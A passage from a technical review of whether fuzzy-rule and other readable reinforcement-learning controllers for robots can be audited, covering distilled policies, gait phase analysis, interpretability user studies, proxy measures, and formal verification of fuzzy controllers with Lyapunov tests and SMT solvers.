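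The students all used readable formats other than fuzzy rules, and they show what those formats can do on this kind of robot. Two kinds of student used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The third kind used formulas that an evolutionary search built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine.

| Student | Variation in the teacher's actions explained | Walking without the teacher |
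|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 95% to 99% | Full test run in all four gaits |
| Formulas | 66% to 73% | At most a couple of gait cycles |

The boosted trees performed well, and one kind earned over 10% more reward than the teacher when walking. But they are a lot to read. Acero and Li used their software's default settings, which would give one of the two kinds 100 trees per joint, or 1,200 for the robot. The formulas were the most compact option, with up to 90 terms, but they failed. Acero and Li point out that a longer search might have found better ones.

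The boosted trees showed only how much each input mattered to each joint. For the hips, the most important input in walking, trotting and bounding was usually a hip command from the previous time step. This explanation is accurate but nearly circular, because it explains a hip's current command mostly by an earlier one. The two kinds of boosted tree also ranked the inputs differently, although both matched the same teacher closely. An auditor who saw only one of them could mistake a property of the student for a property of the teacher.

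One chart for the trotting gait shows how the joints depend on each other. The command to the front left hip rises when the previous command to the hind right thigh was positive and that thigh's angle is negative, falls in the opposite case, and otherwise hardly changes. This connection is plausible because diagonally opposite legs move together in a trot, but a reader must already know that to understand the chart. The chart also covers only one pair of inputs for one joint. As with the mixture of experts, only the researchers interpreted the results.

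As with the explainers for the pendulum, accuracy at single time steps poorly predicted performance over a whole run. When the formulas alternated with the teacher, one step each, they generally matched the other students and outperformed them by 10% or more in pacing and bounding. When the formulas controlled the robot alone, they soon failed because small errors that the teacher had been correcting added up.

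### Behaviour that no rule states

A policy is only half of the loop that produces a gait. The other half is the physics of the robot and the ground:

next state = physics(state, policy(state))

A gait is a cycle of states that arises as the rules interact with the robot's body and the ground. The same rules could produce a different gait on ice or with a heavier body, and reading them would not reveal the change. The four rules for swinging up a pole had a mild form of this problem, because none of them described how the policy keeps the pole upright.

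*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* uses HalfCheetah to illustrate the problem. The researchers recorded 5,000 states from a neural policy that ran well, compressed each state from 17 numbers to two, and grouped similar states together. They tried every number of groups from two to 20 and chose ten, which made it easiest to predict which group would come next.

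The groups follow each other in a fairly regular order. The robot is in the air, lands on its front leg, pulls its rear leg forward, leans back and jumps again. Of the 546 states in the jumping group, 51% lead straight back to the start of this cycle, and 45% lead into a longer one in which the robot leans further back, lands on its rear leg or both legs and jumps once more. In every other group, more than 70% of the states lead to a single next group.

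None of these phases appears in the policy. The researchers found them by watching the policy and the simulator together, and named them by looking at pictures of the robot. They would have had to do the same with a fuzzy rule base.

The phases follow a regular order partly because the researchers chose the number of groups to make the order predictable. The published counts also show that most phases last a single time step. Of the 622 states in the front-leg landing group, for example, only five are followed by another state from the same group. The phases are therefore closer to momentary snapshots than to stages in which the controller follows one strategy for a while.

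To explain the actions within each phase, the researchers modeled each torque as a sum of curves, one for each input. These models explained between 61% and 90% of the variation in the torques. The figure was lowest for the landing on the front leg, which the researchers attribute to sudden impact forces that smooth curves can't follow. A complete description would need up to 10 phases × 6 torques × 17 inputs = 1,020 curves. The researchers mapped which inputs mattered most in each phase instead of showing every curve.

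They also conclude that the gait branches according to how fast the body tips forward or backward, because this speed has a stronger influence on the torques before the longer cycle. That may be right, but the body may already have been tipping, with the torques responding to it. Changing the tipping speed in the simulator at that moment and watching which cycle follows would test this more directly.

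A designer can make some of the sequence explicit by using the current stage of the gait as an input. Acero and Li's neural teachers receive this stage from a small state machine, whose transitions follow hand-written logical rules. The stage was among the three most important inputs for several joints. Fuzzy rules could use it too, as in "IF the stage is landing AND the body is low THEN stiffen the front leg". The reader would then know the intended order of events, although the robot might still depart from it.

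### A fuzzy layer after a neural network

Many designers avoid long rules and unnamed inputs by having a neural network handle perception and pass a short summary to the fuzzy rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LinkDreamer*, use this layout for two cars that share laser scanner data. When the radio link fails, the receiving car loses the other car's data, which might show a cyclist hidden behind a van.

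A TSK system chooses one of five options for each frame. The car can rely on its own sensors, reuse the last data it received, or use a neural network's prediction of what the other car would see now. If the link is working, it can also request a short summary or the full data. The rules have eight inputs:

- the quality of the link, and how fast that quality is changing
- the age of the last summary, and of the last full data
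- the number of frames since the link failed
- the uncertainty of the network's prediction
- how much the other car's view is likely to add
- how much more data the car may transmit

This list is much better than 1,600 unnamed features. Liu and colleagues tested the system on recorded drives with simulated link failures. It scored 90.95 on a standard detection measure during the failures, compared with 82.50 when the car simply went without the other car's data and 91.60 with a perfect link. Replacing the fuzzy rules with a small neural network lowered the score to 89.60, so the rules did not reduce accuracy at this level.

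The controller is less readable than its inputs. With three labels per input, a full grid would have 6,561 rules. Liu and colleagues let rules leave inputs out and use a penalty to weaken unnecessary rules, but they don't report the final number of rules. Each rule has a learned weight and five linear formulas, one for each option, with 45 coefficients in total. They show the fuzzy sets for five inputs, the scores of the options in one state, and the choices made over one stretch of driving, but no complete rule from the trained controller.

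Given the eight numbers, someone auditing this layer could still calculate the choice, trace it to particular rules and change a rule that favoured old data too strongly. The strongest guarantees come from ordinary program logic around the rules. This logic blocks requests for data while the link is down, and blocks the network's prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. Both properties are easy to prove and don't depend on the fuzzy rules.

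The audit can't establish whether the eight numbers are right. Learned estimators produce two of them, the uncertainty of the prediction and the value of the other car's view. Suppose the network wrongly predicts, with low uncertainty, that the road behind the van is empty. The rules select the prediction, as the designer intended, and the car fails to notice the cyclist. Every rule involved is sensible, so auditing the rules doesn't reveal the error.

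The experiments suggest that such mistakes would matter. When the car used the network's prediction in every failure, its score on a stricter measure, which requires more exact object positions, fell to 62.7, below the 68.4 it scored with no data from the other car.

The meaning of "uncertain" can also drift. Liu and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the network's own error estimate, the disagreement between repeated predictions, the length of the failure and a record of past errors, which changes while the car drives. At the end of training, they adjust all the trainable components together, so the fuzzy set for "high uncertainty" and the number it applies to can both change. An auditor would need to check regularly how often the prediction is wrong at each level of reported uncertainty.

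In Qin and Zhao's navigation controller, a neural network turns the laser scan into two "behaviour modes", one for safety and one for efficiency, and a second neural network uses these modes to choose the robot's speed and turn. One fuzzy system, with 600 rules, estimates future reward during training. Another turns the modes into five weights that determine how much the training reward depends on things like collisions and sharp turns. Neither fuzzy system computes the robot's actions, so an auditor who understood every fuzzy rule would still have to explain the two neural networks that do.

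The fuzzy rules did help with training. In one comparison, Qin and Zhao had the robot imitate demonstrations and then explore. With a neural network estimating the rewards, performance began to decline about 40 episodes after the switch to exploration and eventually collapsed, while with fuzzy rules it kept improving. After training on four increasingly difficult simulated rooms, the robot succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts in each, and it also reached its targets in two real rooms. But the explanations don't use the rules, which contain about 56,000 conditions in total if each of the 600 tests the full scan, the target and the action.

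The explanations rely on the modes and weights instead. Qin and Zhao examine four moments in one simulated run and compare the numbers with what a human driver would want. At the start, safety (0.46) and efficiency (0.54) are nearly balanced. When the robot has to turn near obstacles, the penalty weight for turning falls from 0.68 to 0.35 and the collision weight rises to 0.73. Near the end, with the target and some obstacles close by, the safety mode rises to 0.76. These explanations seem reasonable, but they come from a single run that the researchers selected and interpreted themselves.

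In another of Qin and Zhao's experiments, two versions of the controller learned to drive through a narrow corridor with similar success, but one consistently favoured safety while the other shifted towards efficiency. They prefer the second because efficiency suits a corridor. If robots with such different modes can succeed about equally often, the labels may be a poor guide to what the robot will do. Setting the modes by hand and watching whether the robot drives more cautiously would show whether the labels are accurate.

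### Rules for choosing among behaviours

Fuzzy rules make the most sense on a complex robot when they choose its behaviour and leave joint control to another controller. For example, a legged robot might have three behaviours (walk, creep and stop) and two inputs, the distance to the nearest obstacle and how much its feet are slipping. With three labels per input, nine rules cover every combination. An engineer could check them all in a few minutes and notice if one makes the robot walk when an obstacle is close.

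Tracing also becomes practical. A controller that sends commands to 12 joints 50 times a second, such as Acero and Li's, issues 360,000 commands in ten minutes. A layer that chooses a behaviour once a second makes 600 choices in that time, most of which repeat the previous one. An investigator could read the whole log, and each entry would contain words an operator already understands, such as "creep". Hani Hagras's layered controller for a mobile robot uses the same idea.

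This layout avoids much of the trouble described above. The inputs have names, the rules are short, and nobody has to interpret a joint command. A single rule can cover a long stretch of behaviour, because "walk" refers to the whole gait. Liu and colleagues' results are encouraging, since their fuzzy rules chose among five named options at least as well as a neural network, though only in simulated link failures.

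The controller has to select one option rather than average them. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right is safe, but averaging the two steers the robot straight into it. Liu and colleagues therefore select the option with the highest score. This brings back the sudden switches that fuzzy control was meant to smooth out, so during training they also penalize changing options.

Switching between two safe behaviours can still be dangerous. HalfCheetah spends part of every cycle in the air, so a "stop" command that is harmless when it is standing could make it fall mid-jump. Engineers therefore have to test the transitions as well as the behaviours, and may need rules that delay a switch until a suitable phase of the cycle. The underlying walking and creeping controllers can remain neural networks that nobody can read, and an audit of nine rules provides no evidence that either controller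 works.

No one appears to have shown that people can read a fuzzy policy that controls a full humanoid. The closest result is a ten-example policy for Ant, which has 28 inputs, and only the policy's designers interpreted it. Showing example postures might still help with a humanoid, since people are good at judging human poses, but a still picture would show only positions and angles, which are 22 of the 348 inputs of Gymnasium's humanoid. The rest are velocities, forces and other physical quantities.

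## Whether people can use the rules

In nearly every example so far, the people interpreting the rules had built the controller themselves. An overseer usually knows less about the machine, so tests with outside readers are better evidence of what someone can learn from the rules. Few such tests exist for fuzzy rules, and in most of them people give their opinion of a rule base instead of using it to do a task.

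### Asking people which rules are clearer

Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009), in *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, used a web poll to evaluate the formulas most often used to score interpretability. The answers varied so much that at first they seemed to have nothing in common. A closer comparison revealed some recognisable types of user, but the researchers concluded that a numerical index alone would never be widely accepted. Alonso and Magdalena (2009), in *An Experimental Study on the Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, also stress how subjective the judgements in their web poll were.

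Their remedy was an index that adapts to the problem and to the user's criteria. *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index* develops this idea by arranging the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy and letting the user's preferences shape the score. Such an index suits an engineer choosing a controller to maintain, but it is less useful to an outside auditor because a designer could pick preferences that make a particular controller score well.

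Later studies also found that the usual measures of interpretability are unreliable. *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems* asked 25 practitioners whether simpler designs are more interpretable, and their answers varied. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built FuzzIC, a tool that computes several published criteria, and tested those criteria in a user study. Some captured features that made rule bases significantly more interpretable, while others mattered less than expected. In Razak and colleagues' comparisons of crane controllers, even the best formula matched fewer than half of the participants' answers.

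People's opinions of a rule are weak evidence of whether they can audit it, because they can find it clear and still misunderstand it. In a poll, readers would probably rate the mountain car rule "IF the car is left AND its velocity is low THEN push left" as clear even if they thought "low" meant slow instead of rolling left.

### Working out an action by hand

A better test is to give people a state and ask them what the policy will do. The closest published examples use decision trees, so they are only indirect evidence about fuzzy rules. With a tree, people check one yes-or-no condition at a time and reach a single action, without having to average the outputs of several rules.

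Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The policy was for MsPacman, a maze game with nine possible actions. A neural network reduced the screen to 16 numbers, and a decision tree learned to imitate the trained player from those numbers. Participants received the tree and some states and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and after four trials asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, repeated the design with 50 participants.

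One of the four ReShap questions gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. With the tree from the earlier paper, a participant would answer it like this:

- Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? Yes, so go left.
- Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? Yes, so go left.
- Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? Yes, so the action is number 7.

A person can get this task right without knowing how MsPacman works, what feature 12 measures or what action 7 does. It is a useful test of whether someone can follow a tree, but not of whether they understand the player.

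The questions in the ReShap paper also can't be answered with the tree printed there. The tree first splits on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and none of the four questions gives a value for feature 13. They give only features 2, 4 and 12, with values mostly in the thousands, which fits the tree from the earlier paper. Either the ReShap paper prints the wrong questions or its participants read the older tree, which was trained on just 36 states. The newer tree was trained on all the states visited in 1,000 games. If participants read the older tree, their answers reveal little about the method the ReShap paper proposes.

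Qian and colleagues chart the accuracy, response times and trust ratings but don't give an average for any of them in the text. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study's design provides little evidence for or against that. Every participant worked with a decision tree, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse with another kind of policy. High trust is a good sign only if the policy is trustworthy, and the researchers didn't include a deliberately faulty tree to see whether trust would fall.

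Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but measured the game scores with the full trees. The full MsPacman tree matched the original player's score almost exactly. Nobody had scored the short tree, so anyone who approved it would have approved a policy whose performance was unknown.

Qian and colleagues also used a language model to put decisions into words. For one state, its "human-readable explanation" is that the player chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The inputs are still unnamed, so the explanation doesn't mention ghosts, pellets or walls. The team acknowledges that the features lack explicit meaning. Its lunar lander trees test named quantities such as vertical speed, but the human study didn't include those trees.

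Following a fuzzy policy by hand would take far more work than following a tree. With 16 Gaussian rules and 17 inputs, a reader would have to calculate 272 degrees of membership for a single action. Nobody would do this by hand, so a fair test of fuzzy rules would have readers estimate something rougher, such as the direction of the push and whether it is weak or strong. No published study appears to have run such a test with fuzzy policies.

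### Measuring a computer's effort instead of a reader's

Studies with people are expensive, and their results may not apply to other readers or tasks. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two measurements of a computer program instead of human readers. The time the program takes to compute one action is a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

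They distilled neural policies for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games into about 40,000 smaller policies: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small neural networks. They then "unfolded" the policies, translating each one into plain Python with every operation written out. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even when one had many times more parameters than another, because software libraries hide most of the work.

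After unfolding, trees took less time than neural networks because a tree uses only one path for each decision. When compared by size, however, a network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see support for their method in earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. But the results agree only about broad types of model, and at least some of those studies were about classification, such as predicting what a protein does. Nobody read the 40,000 policies to check whether the faster ones were easier to follow.

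Their printed example, a linear policy for mountain car, makes the assumptions behind the method easier to see. It calculates a score for each action and chooses the highest:

- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- no push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

With the car at position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. The calculation takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. A processor does any of these almost instantly, whereas a person can compare two numbers at a glance but may need paper to multiply them. Using running time to measure how easily a person can follow the policy therefore assumes that steps that are fast for a processor are also easy for a reader.

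Both measurements also leave out what the words mean. Swapping "slow" and "fast" throughout a fuzzy controller would mislead readers, but the program would take the same time to run and, since both words have four letters, contain the same number of bytes. Replacing "s[0]" with "car_position" would help most readers but make the source code longer, so the policy would count as less readable when measured by size. Neither measurement would change much if someone wrote a plus sign instead of a minus sign by mistake.

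These measurements are more useful for ruling policies out, because a low score doesn't show that a policy is readable. If computing one action takes a million operations, though, no overseer can follow it by hand, whatever the labels are. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of computing time in Kohler and colleagues' experiments, and none of their small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. Fuzzy rules have similar trouble with high-dimensional robots.

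Counting parts is an even simpler substitute. Ringer and Tokic (2026) count the leaves in a decision tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They cut a lunar lander policy from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its average reward fell from about 237 to 206. The pruned tree is surely easier to read than the original, but leaf counts are less reliable for comparing different trees. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree could seem more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand, and they call for user studies of which measures track human understanding.

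### Language models as judges

Language models can also take the place of human judges. *ORCAID* had six of them score rules extracted from neural policies. ORCAID's own rules divide the states into regions with slanted borders and give a linear formula for the actions in each region. The alternatives were ordinary decision trees and Cubist, an older program that also learns rules with linear formulas. The models answered 15 questions about each set of rules on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without seeing how well the policies performed, and then chose a winner.

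| Task | ORCAID's rules against a decision tree | ORCAID's rules against Cubist's |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 4.3 to 2.1 | 4.4 to 2.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2.6 to 2.8 | 3.0 to 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.6 to 3.0 | 3.5 to 2.7 |

ORCAID won clearly on seven of the nine tasks, including mountain car, but it scored lowest on the two robot tasks. The verdicts on both robots split evenly between ORCAID and a decision tree. So even these judges had trouble seeing ORCAID's readability advantage on the tasks where overseers most need help.

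The scores also seem to depend on what the rules are compared with. ORCAID's rules for HalfCheetah scored 2.6 when compared with a decision tree and 3.5 when compared with Cubist. If the judges read the same rules both times, neither score is a fixed measure of how readable those rules are.

A language model may also have difficulty with different things than a person would. It can process a page of coefficients at once, while a person may skim or give up by the tenth rule. The researchers chose this method partly because human evaluation is costly and depends on the audience. They leave checking the scores against human judgements to future work, and until someone does this, the scores are at best useful for choosing which rules to test on people.

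### Predicting an action is not the same as finding a fault

All of these substitutes aim to measure how easily someone can work out or follow what a policy does. An auditor also needs to notice when the policy does the wrong thing, which is a different skill. For example, the designer of the pole controller forgot the both-negative rule. A careful reader could calculate that the controller pushes a balanced, motionless pole with a force of 3.3, and would get full marks on a prediction test. To find the fault, the reader would also have to know that a balanced pole should get no push, and think to check that state.

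Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured both skills in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model appeared to use either two or eight features of the apartment. The predictions were the same in every version.

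People who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting the model's price estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its estimate for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula overloaded people and drew their attention away from the strange apartment. Estimating prices is very different from controlling a robot, and the participants were not trained auditors. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat people's ability to predict a policy's actions as evidence that they will catch its errors.

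*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment closer to an overseer's work. Its 62 participants had to decide whether a formal specification for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "always stay away from this area until that time".

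They were right only 45% of the time on average. They leaned towards approval, so they did better on valid specifications than on the invalid ones an auditor has to catch. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Fuzzy rules use plainer wording than temporal logic, but checking them is difficult for the same reason. A reader has to imagine how a list of conditions will play out over many steps, and tends to approve a list that looks sensible.

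### When reading did reveal a fault

Reading a policy can work well for finding a fault that is visible in the policy's inputs. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and made the agents' decisions depend on named quantities such as the distance between two objects. Inspecting the policy showed that the agent relied on the position of the opponent's paddle when it should have relied on the position of the ball.

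The agent had played well by relying on the position of the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball and so usually indicates its height. Researchers would never have found this habit from the agent's score alone. It becomes a problem when the opponent moves differently or disappears from the screen, and the researchers could correct it by removing the opponent from the agent's input.

This case supports readable policies in general, and fuzzy rules could have helped in the same way. A rule such as "IF the opponent's paddle is high THEN move up" would look odd to anyone who knows the game. But the inputs had names, the suspicious one stood out, and the researchers reading the policy had built the system. In the closest fuzzy example, Hein and colleagues plotted a balancing policy's two rules and expected it to fail near the end of the track. They were also reading their own work.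 Neither case shows how often an outsider would spot such a fault, or how many similar faults the experts missed.

Rules can also help people choose where a program should search for flaws in a policy. For a simulated swimming robot, *ORCAID* summarised a neural policy with two rules, one for each half of the states. The robot's body is symmetric, so a stroke that works with a joint bent one way should also work with it bent the other way. The researchers flipped the sign of the joint's angle in one rule's condition and had the robot apply that rule in the mirrored states. If the reward goes up, the original policy has probably not learned the symmetry.

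Flipping rules in two-rule summaries often revealed weaknesses in the swimming policies. People supplied the idea of symmetry and interpreted the results, but a program randomly chose which rules to flip and tested each change in hundreds of simulated runs. An auditor could test fuzzy rules the same way for machines with an obvious symmetry, such as a pole on a cart, instead of finding the fault by reading the rules.

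### A test with planted faults

The literature lacks a study in which overseers look for planted faults in fuzzy policies of increasing size. Balancing a pole on a cart would be a convenient task because it has four inputs, so grids with two, three, four and five labels per input give 16, 81, 256 and 625 rules. Researchers could remove a rule, reverse the sign of a consequent, shift a fuzzy set so that it no longer matches its label, or add a pair of large consequents that nearly cancel. Each fault should cause trouble only in states that ordinary test runs rarely reach, so that overseers can't find it by watching the machine.

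The participants should be engineers who understand the task but did not build the policies. One group would get the rules and a simulator, a second would get those plus plots of the fuzzy sets and traces of individual actions, and a third would get only the simulator. Everyone should have the same time. Many of the policies should have no fault, because a participant who calls every policy faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would record false alarms as well as faults found, and check whether each proposed repair fixes the fault without disturbing the rest of the policy.

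Comparing the groups at each size would show how much the rules add to testing. If readers with 81 rules find far more faults than the group with only the simulator, but readers with 256 rules don't, a designer who wants people to audit this kind of controller has a reason to keep it well below 256 rules.

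## Checking rules by machine instead of by reading

An overseer who can't read a rule base of 256 or 5,000 rules can still have a computer check it. The overseer states a property the controller must have, such as never pushing a falling pole further down, and a program tries to prove that the property holds in every state. People then only have to read the property and the result. Control engineers do this for fuzzy systems either by proving that the whole machine settles down or by using a solver to check the controller's output for every possible input.

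### Proving that a machine settles down

Proving that a machine settles down requires a model of how it moves, usually a Takagi-Sugeno model. This is a TSK system whose rules give linear formulas for the machine's motion instead of the controller's actions.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems*, use an example that amounts to a weight on a spring with friction:

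acceleration = −stiffness × position − speed

stiffness = 2 + λ × (1 − sin(position)) / 2

Here λ is a fixed positive number. The stiffness always lies between 2 and 2 + λ, so two rules describe the motion exactly, one for the softest spring and one for the stiffest. Each additional nonlinear term splits every rule into one for the term's lowest value and one for its highest, so a model with p such terms has 2^p rules.

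To prove that the weight comes to rest, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the machine is at rest. The simplest kind is V = xᵀPx, where x lists the position and speed and P is a matrix that the computer has to find. If A is the matrix of one rule's formula, V falls under that rule when

AᵀP + PA < 0

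where "< 0" means that the matrix is negative definite, so V falls from every state except rest. If one P satisfies this for every rule, V also falls under any weighted average of the rules.

Adding a fuzzy controller makes the test longer. In the standard design, the controller has one linear formula, with coefficients F, for each rule of the model, and it uses the same firing strengths. Any model rule i can then be active together with any controller rule j. Their joint effect is G_ij = A_i − B_i × F_j, where B describes how the machine responds to the action. The same P has to satisfy

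- for each rule i, the inequality above with G_ii in place of A
- for each pair of different rules, the same inequality with G_ij + G_ji in place of A

With r rules, that makes r(r + 1)/2 inequalities, which Delmotte and Guerra (2005), in *Discrete Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, give as the usual number.

| Nonlinear terms | Rules | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 136 |
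| 10 | 1,024 | 524,800 |

Standard software solves small sets of such inequalities efficiently, without anyone having to read the rules. But rule explosion is still a problem, because the number of rules grows rapidly with the number of nonlinear terms needed to describe the machine.

### A failed test doesn't show instability

A machine may be stable even if the computer finds no suitable P. The spring is an example. It has no controller, so the test has only two inequalities. Solving them by hand (a new calculation, not one from Lee and Kim) shows that a suitable P exists only when λ is below about 3.83. But the weight comes to rest for any positive λ, because the spring always pulls it towards the centre and friction removes energy whenever it moves.

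The test fails because it has to allow for every sequence of firing strengths, including sequences this spring can't produce. For example, a spring that was soft while the weight moved outwards and stiff while it moved back would add energy to the motion. The real spring's stiffness depends only on position, but the inequalities don't include that fact.

Engineers have found less strict tests, but each has a drawback. One test gives every rule its own P and blends the Ps. The proof then requires a limit on how fast the firing strengths change, and Lee and Kim note that a tighter limit makes the test easier to pass but shrinks the set of starting states it covers. They avoid the limit by treating the membership degrees as part of the machine's state.

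Other tests add inequalities. Márquez Borbón (2015), in *New control and observation schemes based on Takagi-Sugeno models*, describes a two-rule model that a standard fuzzy controller can stabilise. Adding eight rules evenly spaced between the original two makes the system no harder to control. But for the ten rules, a less strict form of the test, designed to miss fewer solutions, had 41,123 inequalities, and the solvers failed.

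Delmotte and Guerra reduce the number to r + 1, which for ten nonlinear terms is 1,025 instead of 524,800. But their controller no longer has a separate formula for each rule. It blends the model's matrices and inverts a matrix at every step, so an auditor would find it harder to trace an action to a rule.

### The proof depends on the model

A stability proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model does. If the friction in the spring example disappears, the weight swings forever, and no one could tell this from the original proof. If the model is exact only within a certain range of states, the proof covers only starting states from which the machine stays within that range.

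These conditions are hard to meet for a robot like HalfCheetah. Márquez Borbón's method for building the model assumes that the nonlinear terms are smooth and bounded, but the forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. The basic test proves that a machine settles at one point, whereas a running robot is supposed to keep moving. The standard test also assumes that the controller uses the model's firing strengths, which a policy with its own learned fuzzy sets generally doesn't.

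### Searching for a counterexample

If a property concerns only a controller's inputs and outputs, a solver can check it without a model of the machine. The solver searches for a state that violates the property and either returns one or proves that none exists.

Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, did this for an inverted pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The controller had seven labels for each of its two inputs, which gives 49 rules. The fuzzy sets were triangular and AND multiplied their degrees, so between neighbouring peaks the whole controller reduces to

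torque = a × angle error + b × error rate + c × angle error × error rate + d

with different constants in each of 36 regions. Arnett and colleagues gave these formulas to Z3, a solver from Microsoft.

The first property was that the controller must never apply torque towards the side to which the pendulum is leaning and swinging. Z3 proved it in all 36 regions. When the team planted a rule with the wrong sign, Z3 found the region with the fault. A careful reader could probably have found it too, because the printed rules form a neat table and the bad entry stands out. The solver would help more with learned rules that follow no visible pattern.

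The second property was stability, which did require a model of the pendulum. Arnett and colleagues chose a Lyapunov function and checked whether it could ever rise. A grid of test points had shown no violations, but Z3 found violations in eight regions. They point out that these violations don't mean the controller is unstable, and 5,000 simulated runs starting in those regions suggested it was stable.

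Their linear controller, included for comparison, failed the same test. A different function proves that it is stable, as a short calculation from their published equations shows:

V = 0.5 × speed² + 169.5 × angle² − 14.7 × (1 − cos(angle))

This V changes at a rate of −22.8 × speed², so it never rises. The fuzzy controller's eight violations may likewise be due to the choice of function.

### Repairing a controller with a solver's help

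In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) checked a learned controller for short battles in the video game StarCraft II. The controller commands marines, an aircraft that heals them, and a tank whose shells also hurt nearby friendly units. It is a genetic fuzzy tree with 150 rules, divided among small systems with two inputs each. A single flat system would need about 39 million rules. The division also lets the solver check the tank's 75 rules without considering the others.

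After training, the team checked four properties:

| Property | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A very healthy marine that isn't under attack gets a very low healing priority | Violated (0.3, limit 0.25) | Changed one rule's output from "low" to "very low" |
| A marine gives very low priority to a nearly dead target that another marine has chosen | Proved | None needed |
| The tank fires near a weakened marine only if the shot would do very high damage | Violated (0.55, limit 0.5) | Lowered the outputs of the rules that judge whether a shot is safe |
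| The tank never fires if the shot would hit a friendly unit | Violated in the same state | Tuned the rules further by hand |

Ernest and colleagues changed the rules until the solver proved each property. The healing repair is the best case for fuzzy rules in this literature, because only one rule fired in the counterexample state. The engineers could see which rule was wrong and fix it by changing its output label. The tank repairs were less direct, because three connected systems determine whether the tank fires, and changing any of them could have worked.

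Proving a property can also make a controller worse. Under the fourth property, the tank held its fire while enemies surrounded a marine, and by the end of the team's demonstration all the marines had died and the mission had failed.

The proofs cover only the controller's outputs. Proving that no marine will die in battle would also require a model of the game's movement and damage, which Ernest and colleagues leave to future work. The same limit applies to a drone that has to stay inside a virtual corridor, a task for which Arnett's team has written safety specifications, according to Research Outreach. All three researchers on the StarCraft study work for Thales, which sells the software they used. They can't share the software or the trained controller, so outsiders can't easily repeat the proofs.

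### Are readable policies cheaper to verify?

If readable policies were also easier to verify, designers would have a second reason to prefer them. Kohler and colleagues tested this with 500 random queries for each task. Each query checked whether the policy could ever take an action within a given range when the state was within a given range. For a lunar lander, a useful query would check whether the policy ever pushes towards the ground when the lander is already close to it.

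Kohler and colleagues measure a policy's size and running speed in place of its readability, and they found that verification time fell steeply as policies became smaller and faster. But they verified only small neural networks, because decision trees need different software and the times wouldn't be comparable. They also reported times only for queries where the solver proved that no such state exists. The experiment therefore shows that smaller networks take less time to verify than larger ones, but not that rules take less time than networks.

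Neural networks are strong competitors to fuzzy rules here because machines can check them too. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle networks with millions of parameters, although mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to one image can alter its label. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to prove the stability of neural controllers for a simulated pendulum and a drone that moves in two dimensions. The fuzzy controllers described above had at most four inputs per decision, and neither study of them gives solver times.

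As of 2026, a solver's ability to check fuzzy rules is a weak reason to choose them over a network. Some rule bases may even be harder to check. A full grid for HalfCheetah with three triangular sets per input has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 regions, and the formula in each region can have that many terms. The neural policy for the same robot has 71,942 parameters. Clustering avoids the grid but usually introduces Gaussian sets, whose exponentials Z3 can't handle exactly. Arnett and colleagues had the same problem with a sine and replaced it with a polynomial approximation.

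No published study appears to have checked the same properties of a fuzzy policy and a neural one trained for the same task. A fair comparison would also have to measure how long engineers take to fix each policy after a counterexample, since the healing rule suggests that fuzzy rules may be quicker to repair.

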